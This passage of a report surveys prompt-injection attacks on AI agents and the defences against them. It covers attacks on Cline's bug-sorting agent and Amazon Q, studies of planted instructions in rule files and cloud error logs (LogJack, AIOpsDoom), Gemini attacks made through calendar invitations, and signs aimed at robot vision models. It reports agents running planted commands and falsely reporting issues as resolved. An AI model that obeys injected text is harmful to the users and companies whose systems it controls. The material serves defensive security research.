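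None of this catches a customer who placed the order and falsely says it never arrived. The order and the card are hers, and the agent may well believe her. A refund cap like the one in OpenAI's comparison would at least limit the loss.

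## Coding agents in the software release process

An agent that works inside a software project can affect far more people than Meta's assistant, which gave away accounts one conversation at a time, because whatever the project publishes ends up on its users' computers. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs, set up such an agent to sort bug reports. For the next seven weeks, anyone with a free GitHub account could have used it to reach the credentials for publishing Cline. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorized version of Cline.

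### How a program gets to its users

Cline is developed publicly on GitHub, where anyone can file a bug report, called an issue. Like most software projects, Cline uses build automation for routine work. When a chosen event occurs, such as a new issue or a set time each night, GitHub starts a temporary computer and runs a list of steps, called a workflow, on it. One workflow may test a proposed change, and another may package the program and upload it to a package registry, a public store from which computers download software by name.

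Cline's command-line version is on the npm registry, and its extension for code editors is on the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. A registry accepts a new version from anyone with a valid publishing credential, often a secret string called a token. Many users let their editor install updates automatically, so someone who steals the token can run code on those users' computers without contacting them.

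### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and drafted a first response. Later that month the security researcher Adnan Khan found a weakness in the workflow, which he describes in *Clinejection* (2026). The agent needed only enough authority to read the issue, look through the code and post a comment. Its GitHub permissions matched this fairly well, since it could write to issues but couldn't change Cline's code.

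However, the maintainers let the agent run any command on the temporary computer, and they let every GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the prompt. Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, and in every attempt his titles led Claude to download and run code he had written.

Code planted this way would run on a temporary GitHub machine, without permission to change the project. But it could write to a cache, where GitHub keeps files so that workflows don't have to download them again. GitHub gave the bug-sorting workflow access to the cache even though the workflow didn't use it. The workflow that published a test version of Cline every night held the publishing tokens and loaded files from the same cache. An attacker could replace those files and wait for the nightly run.

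Cline's tokens for publishing the test version could also publish the regular version. On the Marketplace and OpenVSX, a token is tied to a publisher and can upload any of that publisher's extensions. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released both versions under the same package name.

The bug-sorting agent was able to update Cline as an unintended side effect of other decisions. The cache saved a few minutes per build, and a single package name was presumably simpler than two. Someone applying David C's worst-case rule to the agent's listed tools and credentials could easily have missed the danger, because the publishing tokens belonged to a different workflow. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

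Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and edit files, and not using caches in workflows that hold publishing tokens. Either change would have blocked this attack path. He also suggested publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials, which would have confined the harm to people who install test versions.

### The attack came before the disclosure

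Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company three more times over the next five weeks. He received only an automatic ticket number and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

By then someone had already used the method. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the events from a public archive of GitHub activity. On January 28, twelve days before Khan published, an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation opened an issue in Cline's repository. The issue's title closely followed one of Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker found them there.

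The link between this issue and the stolen token is less certain. From January 31 to February 3, Cline's nightly workflow failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of a cache-tampering tool he had released. He considered the bug-sorting agent the most obvious entry point, but wrote that the actual one was unclear. Bargury is more confident of the link, though the attacker had deleted the scripts that would have shown what the planted code did. The timing and the copied title make his account likely.

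While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, a mistake that had nothing to do with AI. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and the company replied that it had revoked all the old tokens. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

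Cline had told Khan that its regular releases required a maintainer's approval. But that rule applied to Cline's own workflow, which anyone with the token could bypass by uploading directly to npm.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The attacker's only change to the Cline package was an extra instruction that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline compared the package with the previous version and found the program itself identical, byte for byte. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The attack did not affect the editor extensions, which have far more users.

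Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of affected machines is unknown but may well be lower, because a build server can download the same package many times a day.

Opinions differ on how dangerous it was to install OpenClaw. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, calls it a persistent foothold because OpenClaw can run in the background with access to a user's files and commands. Cline says it posed no security risk. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rates the impact as low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). His assessment fits the single line the attacker added, which only installed the program.

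Bargury reads the episode as a bug hunter's demonstration. An attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that steals passwords, and Cline runs on developers' computers, which often store keys to other companies' code and cloud accounts. Some of those developers publish software themselves, so a worse payload could have spread to their users too.

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. Earlier versions had come from Cline's build automation with a signed record of their source code, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. npm accepted it anyway because the old token still worked. Plate advises projects to disable such tokens, and Cline now publishes only through its automation. A release can still carry a valid record if an attacker plants code inside the publishing workflow, so Cline has also stopped using caches in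 workflows that handle publishing credentials.

Users can protect themselves by waiting to install new package versions. StepSecurity sells a check that holds them back for two days by default, which would have kept out version 2.3.0 but would also delay an urgent security fix.

### A destructive prompt inside Amazon's product

In the Cline attack, the planted text targeted the project's own agent, and users received an ordinary piece of software. In July 2025, an attacker instead put a prompt into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, so that the next update would deliver it to users' agents.

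The attacker got in through a conventional security error. A GitHub token in the project's build configuration had broader permissions than it should have, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and Amazon's automation included that code in version 1.84.0 of the extension. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) dates the change to July 13 and reports that the extension had nearly one million installs. The commands in the added code were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

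The added code was supposed to call Amazon's command-line agent whenever the extension started, as described in Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. It contained a syntax error and never ran. AWS inspected the code and found that it had not changed any customer's systems. Amazon revoked the token and replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

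Customers were unharmed because the attacker's typing error kept the prompt from reaching a model. The incident therefore provides no evidence about whether the agent would have refused to follow it. Treating emails and web pages as untrusted would not have helped much, because the prompt arrived inside an official update from the agent's vendor.

### Other projects with the same weakness

Other projects have workflows with the same kind of weakness as Cline's. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed that an outsider could exploit 496 of them. In 86.5% of these, the outsider's text could enter through an issue's title or body, as it did at Cline. The count covers workflows where an outsider's text can reach a model and influence what happens next, but it does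 not measure how often the model would follow instructions in that text. When Wang and colleagues tried to report 187 cases to maintainers, 102 of the repositories had no private channel for security reports.

Actual attacks appear to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for instructions hidden from human readers. They found 43 attacks, of which 17 addressed a project's issue-sorting agent and 19 tried to steal credentials. Most were still online in November 2026, because closing an issue leaves its text in place. The true number is higher, since the study counted only hidden text and would have missed attacks like the one on Cline, which was in a visible title.

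### Instructions in files that developers import

Coding agents also run on developers' own machines, where they read rule files that describe how a project's code should look. Developers often download these files from strangers. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when such a file contains an attacker's instructions. The 314 instructions in its system, AIShellJack, are based on a public catalogue of hacking techniques and range from listing files to creating new user accounts.

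For each test, the system opened a real codebase in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, loaded a rule file with one planted instruction and asked the assistant to tidy up the code. An attack counted as successful if the assistant ran a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if the assistant didn't complete the attack. In a manual check of 339 results, about 90% of the successful attacks were complete.

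With automatic model selection, Cursor carried out between 67 and 84% of the planted instructions, depending on the codebase. Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 41%. Success rates changed little with the developer's request but a great deal with the attacker's wording. Two plainer versions of the planted text succeeded at most once in 20 attempts.

These figures date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues ran each test once. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the prompts that ask a developer to approve each command were turned off and the assistant was supposed to follow the rule file. Approval prompts are only a partial defence, however. A follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), notes that an assistant barred from running commands can still write them into source code, which the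 developer later runs.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of instruction files from that of ordinary text. The researchers ran attacks in live GitHub workflows where agents review code from outside contributors. In some attacks, the contributor wrote instructions in an issue or in the description of the proposed change. In others, the contributor added an instruction file to the change, and the agent's software loaded it as though the project's owner had written it.

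Only three of the nine models, all small or older, followed any instructions in descriptions and issues. Seven, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the instructions in both file attacks they faced, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack only five times, and they estimate that a model that resisted all five could still fail up to 43% of the time. With so few attacks per model, the results can't be compared with AIShellJack's 84% to infer a trend. They do show that a model can resist instructions in a stranger's message but follow instructions in a file from the same stranger, because the software presents the file as the owner's.

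Nakibly and Babo also replayed their 43 real attacks on five recent models, giving each model simulated tools and one response. Four models never complied. The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight of the attacks (19%) at least in part. A project may well choose such a model to read every new issue because it is fast. Larger models can also be vulnerable. Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and Khan's titles worked on it every time.

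An attacker can also plant malicious code instead of instructions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put code that leaks a secret into 20 real projects and gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks. When the task was to run the project's tests, the secret leaked in 45.5% of about 480 attempts, compared with 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Security rules in the prompt made the agent warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the leaks, partly because the warning often came after the code had run.

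### A reviewer that overlooks a flaw

Cline removed the agent and promised that any replacement would be read-only, without command access. That protects the credentials, but an agent that only reads and comments can still affect the software users receive. In one GitInject attack, a contributor submitted a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a file instructing the reviewing agent to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent but not when it was present.

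Isbarov and colleagues tested several restrictions against nine attacks. Removing the agent's command access stopped four attacks, but none of the four that aimed to corrupt a review. The only restriction that stopped all nine was refusing automated review to contributors outside a trusted list, but outside contributions are the ones that most need checking. A maintainer still has to accept a flawed change before it reaches anyone. If she relies on the agent's review, the flaw goes out in the next release, published with the project's own credentials and a valid signed record.

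## Cloud operations agents that read error logs

An attacker may be able to get text in front of an agent that manages a company's cloud servers just by sending a request that fails, whereas the attacker who targeted Cline's agent needed a GitHub account.

Companies rent servers, databases and storage from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the software running there records events in logs. When something breaks, an engineer searches the logs for the cause and fixes the problem, perhaps by restarting a service or changing a setting. Operations agents now do some of this work. An agent starts when an alert fires or an engineer asks a question. It reads the logs, then proposes a repair or carries it out.

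An error log is most useful when it includes what caused the error. Suppose a visitor to an online shop tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist. The application records the failed login and what he typed, so that an engineer can later tell a misspelled name from someone guessing accounts. If he types a sentence into the username box, the application records that too. The shop correctly rejects the login, but his text is now in the log, even though he has no account at the shop and no permissions at AWS.

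The planted text is harder to spot here than it was in Copilot's email because the agent reads that log to find a repair. An assistant summarising a mailbox has little reason to run a command it finds in a message. Genuine error messages often name a missing package, and incident reports list the steps that fixed an earlier fault, so a planted repair resembles what the agent is looking for. The same risk extends to the system's other telemetry, such as error counts and traces of a request's path between services. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

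### LogJack

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models run commands planted in logs. It used 42 test entries stored in real AWS resources, including application logs, error reports and software build output. Ten entries were harmless. The other 32 contained attacks meant to widen an account's permissions, leak data, change settings or create resources, and six of the 32 tried to run the attacker's own code. Some attacks were crude, while others imitated a company's repair instructions, with an invented procedure number.

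Each of the eight models had three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The command tools accepted any command, but the test software intercepted them all and ran none. Shah gave each model every entry five times under each of three sets of instructions. The standard set described a cloud debugging assistant that could investigate and fix issues. A cautious version added that the model should report its findings and not execute any fixes, and an eager version told it to execute a fix as soon as it found one. Each run on an attack entry counted as one attempt, so each model made 160 attempts under each set.

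Shah counted a model as obeying verbatim if its first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. Shah also counted runs with any dangerous command, including commands the model generated itself. Commands counted as dangerous if they matched a list of text patterns, which Shah had not validated. The patterns covered, for example, changes to access rights and downloads that run immediately.

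The first three columns of figures below are for the standard instructions.

| Model | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on harmless entries | Ran the planted command when told not to execute fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
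| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Shah ran the tests on April 9 and 10, 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were already old then, and newer models have appeared since, so the table is a poor guide to which company's current model is safest. It does show that results differed greatly between models given the same entries and tools.

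When told not to execute fixes, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2% of attempts, but Llama still ran it in 48 of 160. Under the same wording, Llama ran no dangerous commands in 50 runs on harmless entries, so the planted text overcame an instruction it otherwise followed. Even for the other models, the instruction is only another sentence in the context, and an agent that follows it can no longer do repairs.

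Shah gives attack results under the eager instructions only for the six entries that tried to run the attacker's code. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the code in all 30 attempts, up from 29, and GPT-4o ran it in 28, up from 22. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, for no obvious reason. Neither Claude model ran the code under any instructions.

### Dangerous commands without an attacker

Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 15.6% of attacks, but it also did so in 18% of runs on harmless entries, so the 15.6% doesn't show that the attacks had any effect. Stronger evidence comes from the 8.8% rate at which it issued the exact planted command, since the model is very unlikely to have arrived at that command by itself.

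Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command as written, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attacks and in none of its 50 runs on harmless entries. This suggests that the planted text affected its behavior even when it rejected the planted command. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 50 runs used only ten entries. If Sonnet responded the same way every time it saw a given entry, and about a fifth of all entries led to dangerous commands with or without planted text, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that none of the ten harmless entries did. The harmless entries may also have given Sonnet less to repair, since some reported incidents that staff had already resolved. Pairs of entries that differed only in the planted text would test this better.

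Llama issued dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 runs on harmless entries. Shah included the resolved incidents to see whether models would repeat old repairs, and warns that an agent that treats everything in a log as an order can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. A company running such an agent could lose a database because of its own incident records.

### Noticing an attack and acting safely

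Claude Opus identified an injection in 80% of attacks and Claude Sonnet in 72%. Shah compares these rates with the models' dangerous commands and concludes that detecting an attack doesn't prevent a model from acting on it.

The totals alone don't prove this. Opus detected 128 of the 160 attacks and issued dangerous commands in 25, which could all have been among the 32 it missed. One of Gemini's responses is better evidence. Gemini called an entry suspicious and removed a web address that data would have been sent to, but then issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting in a production system. Because Gemini edited the command, the attempt didn't count as verbatim obedience. The first column of the table therefore understates how often attackers got part of what they wanted.

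A model can also avoid running the planted command without detecting the attack. Devstral detected 10% of the attacks but ran the planted command in only 15.6% of attempts.

A model can flag an injected log entry and still act unsafely, probably because the agent still has to fix the original fault. It still has its tools, and it must decide which parts of the log to believe. If an attacker plants both a false diagnosis and a false remedy, the model may reject the remedy but accept the diagnosis and work on the wrong problem.

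Disguising an attack also affected whether it worked. GPT-4o resisted one crude attack in all five attempts, but all five attempts succeeded when the attack cited an invented company procedure. Devstral ran the same disguised command every time, and its output justified this by stating that the logs documented the solution. These results fit Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar kinds of attack.

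### Why input filters missed the planted text

Shah also tested the entries on four products meant to catch prompt injections before a model acts on them. Google's Model Armor caught none of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught only the most blatant one, and the classifier also flagged a harmless entry. The AWS product didn't inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs.

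The filters recognised the same attacks once Shah removed the surrounding timestamps, service names and lines of error output. According to Shah, the classifiers learned from direct attacks, in which someone openly tells a model to disregard its instructions, and the surrounding log makes a command look routine. When Shah reported the problem, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters, however serious.

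A filter that also examined the agent's outgoing commands would have more evidence to use, because a command that downloads and runs a program looks much the same however the surrounding log is written. Shah found that such checks caught some but not all attacks.

### AIOpsDoom

LogJack begins with the attacker's text already in the log. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole attack on AIOps (AI in IT operations), starting from a stranger who can only use a public website. Its automated tool, AIOpsDoom, explores the site and makes requests that are likely to fail, each carrying planted text. The errors put that text into the telemetry. Enough errors also set off the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a real fault.

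The planted text gives a false cause for the errors and a matching repair, with no instruction to abandon the task. In the experiments, the repair was to install software from the attacker's source, return to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because it offers the agent an easy way to finish its job.

Pasquini and colleagues presented an expanded version of the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested all 36 combinations of three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system), two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three malicious repairs, running each combination five times. An attempt succeeded if the agent's final repair matched the attacker's within 35 actions. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers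 found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 attempts. In the original version, the rate was 89.2% over 120 attempts on two of the applications. The attack worked less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). The success rate was lowest on the booking system, at 82%, because outsiders could influence only the telemetry that recorded web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the injected text.

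Pasquini and colleagues then returned to the set-up that had been easiest to attack and replaced the false diagnosis with ten stock phrases of the kind people use against chatbots. They still requested a malicious repair and delivered the request in the same way. None of these attempts worked, and the agent identified the telemetry as malicious in more than half of them. A company that tested its agent only with well-known phrases would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

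The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the company's web server and added it to the explanation, a detail the attacker hadn't supplied. An engineer reviewing that repair would see an accurate internal detail and might reasonably take it as a sign that the agent had investigated properly, which makes human approval a weaker check in such cases.

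Filters did little better here than in LogJack. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted text, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. Pasquini and colleagues blame the log format, as Shah does, but also the content of the planted text. A false diagnosis stays within the agent's task, so it contains no new instructions for a filter to detect. Better training on logs might help with the format, but a filter probably couldn't catch a plausible but false statement about a server without investigating the server.

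### Replacing strangers' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that identifies which telemetry fields outsiders can write to, rather than trying to judge whether text is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the company runs the attack tool against its own application with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. AIOpsShield then builds a template for each kind of telemetry entry, recording the fields where the marker appeared as coming from outside.

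When the agent requests a log, software between the log and the model replaces fields that can contain visitors' text with neutral labels. A failed login might appear under the name "User#12", whether the visitor typed a real username or a paragraph of false advice. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user caused 40 errors. Engineers keep the original log.

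With this protection in place, none of the attacks succeeded. To test whether the protection made the agent less effective, the researchers gave it 12 tasks involving genuine faults, three times each, with and without the protection. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

This test favoured the defence. The 12 tasks came from just two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrongly configured port, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. Some real faults do, such as a shop's checkout crashing whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. An engineer could find that cause in the original log, but an agent that sees only "User#12" instead of the surname can't.

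The defence also depends on finding every field that a stranger can fill. The company has an advantage because it can read its own code, while the attacker usually can't. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry has too little structure for a template. That would be a problem for several of LogJack's entries, such as incident reports and build output, where much of the useful information is free text. The researchers also say the system doesn't protect against an attacker who reaches the agent another way, for instance through a malicious tool.

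### Agents in commercial use

Neither study attacked a production agent. Shah's test agent could issue any command, and Shah notes that real ones may be more restricted, which would reduce the damage. Pasquini and colleagues counted a repair as a success when the agent submitted it, so their 90% success rate doesn't measure how many engineers would have approved it. They also assumed the operators weren't expecting such an attack. Neither study shows how often anyone attempts this kind of attack, or how many companies let an agent both read logs and change systems.

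*Read Between The Logs*, a July 2025 conference talk, described a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers. An attacker could plant text in a customer's logs, and an employee who reviewed those logs with the assistant might get a phishing message or lose data.

In August 2026 the security startup Tenet demonstrated attacks on agents connected to three widely used services. One attack used Cloudflare, which sits in front of websites and blocks suspicious requests. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that Cloudflare blocked the attacker's request and logged it word for word. When someone later asked an agent to review the event, the agent changed the company's domain settings to point to the attacker's server and reported the issue as resolved. Such a change can redirect a company's email as well as its website.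 According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet found at least 48 organisations whose set-up might be vulnerable, six of them in the Fortune 500.

The attack worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never ran a planted command verbatim in LogJack. Ten attempts is a small sample, and Tenet sells protection against rogue agents. Tenet also counted a changed domain as a success, whereas Shah required an exact match. But the wording of the attacks may well explain much of the gap. Shah used 32 fixed entries, whereas Tenet reports that in a laboratory test it had one AI agent refine an attack on another, using each refusal to learn what wording the target would accept. A score of 0% on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who can keep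 rewriting.

Another of Tenet's attacks used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Sentry customers' websites often expose the identifier needed to submit a report, so a stranger can submit a false one. Sentry's agent, Seer, read the false report and repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. A coding agent then followed Seer's advice, which no longer appeared to come from an outsider, and ran the attacker's code. Replacing one field with a label would have stopped the Cloudflare attack but not this one, because the attacker wrote the entire report.

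Some companies avoid the worst outcomes by limiting what the agent can do. In the security documentation for its DevOps Agent, AWS names logs as a possible source of injected instructions and explains that the agent's built-in tools can't change a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases. Customers can also connect their own tools, which AWS advises them to limit to read-only access. AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that the agent's data sources are trustworthy, but a company with a public website can't really guarantee this because its error logs can include text sent by strangers.

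Other vendors are moving towards more automatic repairs. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a NeuBird product, introduced in December 2026, whose agent takes charge of an incident and brings in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, told the publication that the agent can find a security patch, build it and help roll it out "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's policies and approvals. No engineer can review a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approvals would have to be rules that software checks.

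## Smart homes and robots that follow planted instructions

An assistant that controls household devices can open a window or turn on a boiler as easily as a cloud agent can change a server's settings. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that an outsider could make Google's Gemini assistant do both by sending its user a calendar invitation. They ran the attacks only on their own accounts and in their own homes.

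### From the calendar to the window

Gemini can read a user's email and calendar, and on a phone it can also operate devices connected to Google Home, such as lights, thermostats and locks. An attacker who knows a resident's email address can send her a meeting invitation with instructions in the title. Google Calendar may add the meeting before she responds. She can limit this to senders she knows, but Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default setting. The limit also would not stop some of the most likely attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, because they are known senders.

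Later she asks Gemini what she has on this week. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, the home and so on. To stop one agent from misusing another, Google kept each agent's context separate and let only the orchestrator start agents, so the calendar agent couldn't open a window.

As designed, the calendar agent returned the titles of the resident's meetings, including one that was the attacker's instruction. The orchestrator, the only model that could start the Google Home agent, read that title along with the rest. It then started the Google Home agent, which opened the window with the permission the resident had granted for her own use.

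### Why the window opened later

The planted text made Gemini wait to open the window until after it had read the calendar and the user had said something ordinary, such as thanking it for the list of meetings.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found this trick earlier. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that Gemini generally didn't call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data. That protection covered the step in which the untrusted text arrived. At the next message, the text was still in the context, but the newest input came from the user, and the model treated it as a request for the action. In almost any polite conversation with an assistant, the user eventually gives a suitable reply.

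The delay also makes the attack harder to trace. A resident who says thanks and then hears the boiler come on has little reason to suspect a meeting title that came up a minute earlier.

Rehberger reported the technique to Google before December 2023. In December 2024, he reported a version that changed Gemini's long-term memory. Nassi and colleagues used the technique on household devices in early 2025.

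### Three ways for an instruction to last

The planted text normally affects Gemini only during that conversation, but the invitation stays in the calendar. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that the text can take effect again whenever the user asks about her events, but only if Gemini retrieves that event and follows the planted instructions. The user can end the problem by deleting the meeting.

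False information planted in an agent's long-term memory is harder to clean up because it can remain after the document that planted it is gone. Gemini can store facts about a user under "Saved Info" and use them in later conversations. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. The summary ended by offering to tell the user more. When he answered, Gemini saved several false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old, and it repeated that age when he asked how old he was. Declining the offer would also have caused Gemini to save the false facts.

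Google rated this as low in both likelihood and impact. Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the stored entries, so an attentive user could have removed them. A wrong age is harmless. Nassi and colleagues describe a more harmful entry, which makes the assistant recommend a particular investment in every future conversation. Neither source shows a saved memory operating a household device.

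### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

The invitation study covers 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. Some involve other apps on an Android phone. In one of these, Gemini opened Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker. In another, it opened a web page, which gave the attacker the phone's IP address and so its rough location.

| Risk rating | Scenarios |
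|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing the titles of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; turning on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | False information in memory |

The paper describes all 14 attacks as demonstrated, which is slightly overstated. It takes the memory attack from Rehberger, and it infers that the phishing attack and the worm would work because simpler attacks did.

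The paper also states that 73% of the threats are rated high or above, but its table gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. The Zoom attack may have been counted twice, since it was run through both an invitation and an email. That would make 11 out of 15, or 73%.

Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from a car cybersecurity standard. Each rating combines an attack's impact with its likelihood. For impact, they scored the possible financial, operational, safety and privacy damage and kept the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged six scores: the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge of the target, preparation time and window of opportunity, and how much the user has to do. They rated every attack except phishing "very likely", because the attacker needed only a laptop, an email address and less than a day's work, and the user only had to ask a question they ask often.

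These scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt. The study gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often Gemini would follow instructions planted in such an invitation.

Nassi and colleagues gave the windows a "critical" rating for privacy, because someone outside could photograph the resident. They rated the danger that a burglar could climb in as "severe", one level lower. In the safety category, they reserved "critical" for outcomes that could kill, and none of the 14 scenarios received that rating.

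### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google on February 22, 2025, and gave it 90 days to respond. Google says it then sped up its existing work on defences and released them before publication. Gemini now asks for the user's explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including controlling devices. Google also tightened its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to filter out planted instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held.

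Google's statement describes the scenarios as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live product. The company still changed the product for every user in response.

Nassi and colleagues calculated that a broader set of defences would bring every rating down to medium or below. They assumed, without testing it, that an attacker would then need months of work, a cluster of specialised processors and detailed knowledge of Google's protections. In January 2026 SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had also used an invitation against Gemini, this time with the text in the description field, and could extract private meeting data. Google had fixed the flaw by then. The flaw concerned data, not devices, so it doesn't show that the approval step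 for devices failed.

### Instructions on a sign

A robot with a camera can pick up instructions from anything in view. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed signs to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and measured how often a sign changed the model's decision about where to fly or drive.

An attacker who plants instructions on a sign doesn't need an account or even the victim's email address. He needs a spot the camera will see, such as his own roof or the back of his own car, and he can take the sign down afterwards. This attack is also harder for the owner to block. A rule that calendar text may never control a smart home would barely inconvenience the resident, since meeting titles don't need to operate windows. But a self-driving car must obey some of the signs it sees, including one held up by a road worker it has never encountered before.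 Burbano and colleagues note that checking who wrote an instruction works for the members of a household but not on a public street.

They did assume an attacker who knows the robot's task and its model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. A language model proposed short phrases and learned from the target's responses. A search program then chose among the phrases and varied the colours. The words mattered most, but in the drone landing task GPT-4o obeyed plain black-and-white signs in 25.5% of cases and optimised ones in about 73%.

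The study had four tasks:

- **Emergency landing.** A drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one in images from a simulator. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving.** A system called DriveLM questions the model about photographs of real streets and picks an action, such as braking for pedestrians. The attacker's sign is meant to produce a different, unsafe action.
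- **Finding a police car.** A drone system called CloudTrack searches simulated streets for a patrol car. The attacker labels a civilian car as the one it wants.
- **Robotic car.** A small real car faces a second one blocking its way and should stop. The attacker tapes a printed sign to the obstacle or places it to one side.

The figures below give the share of images for which the model chose what the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the researchers hadn't used these images when designing the signs.

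| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
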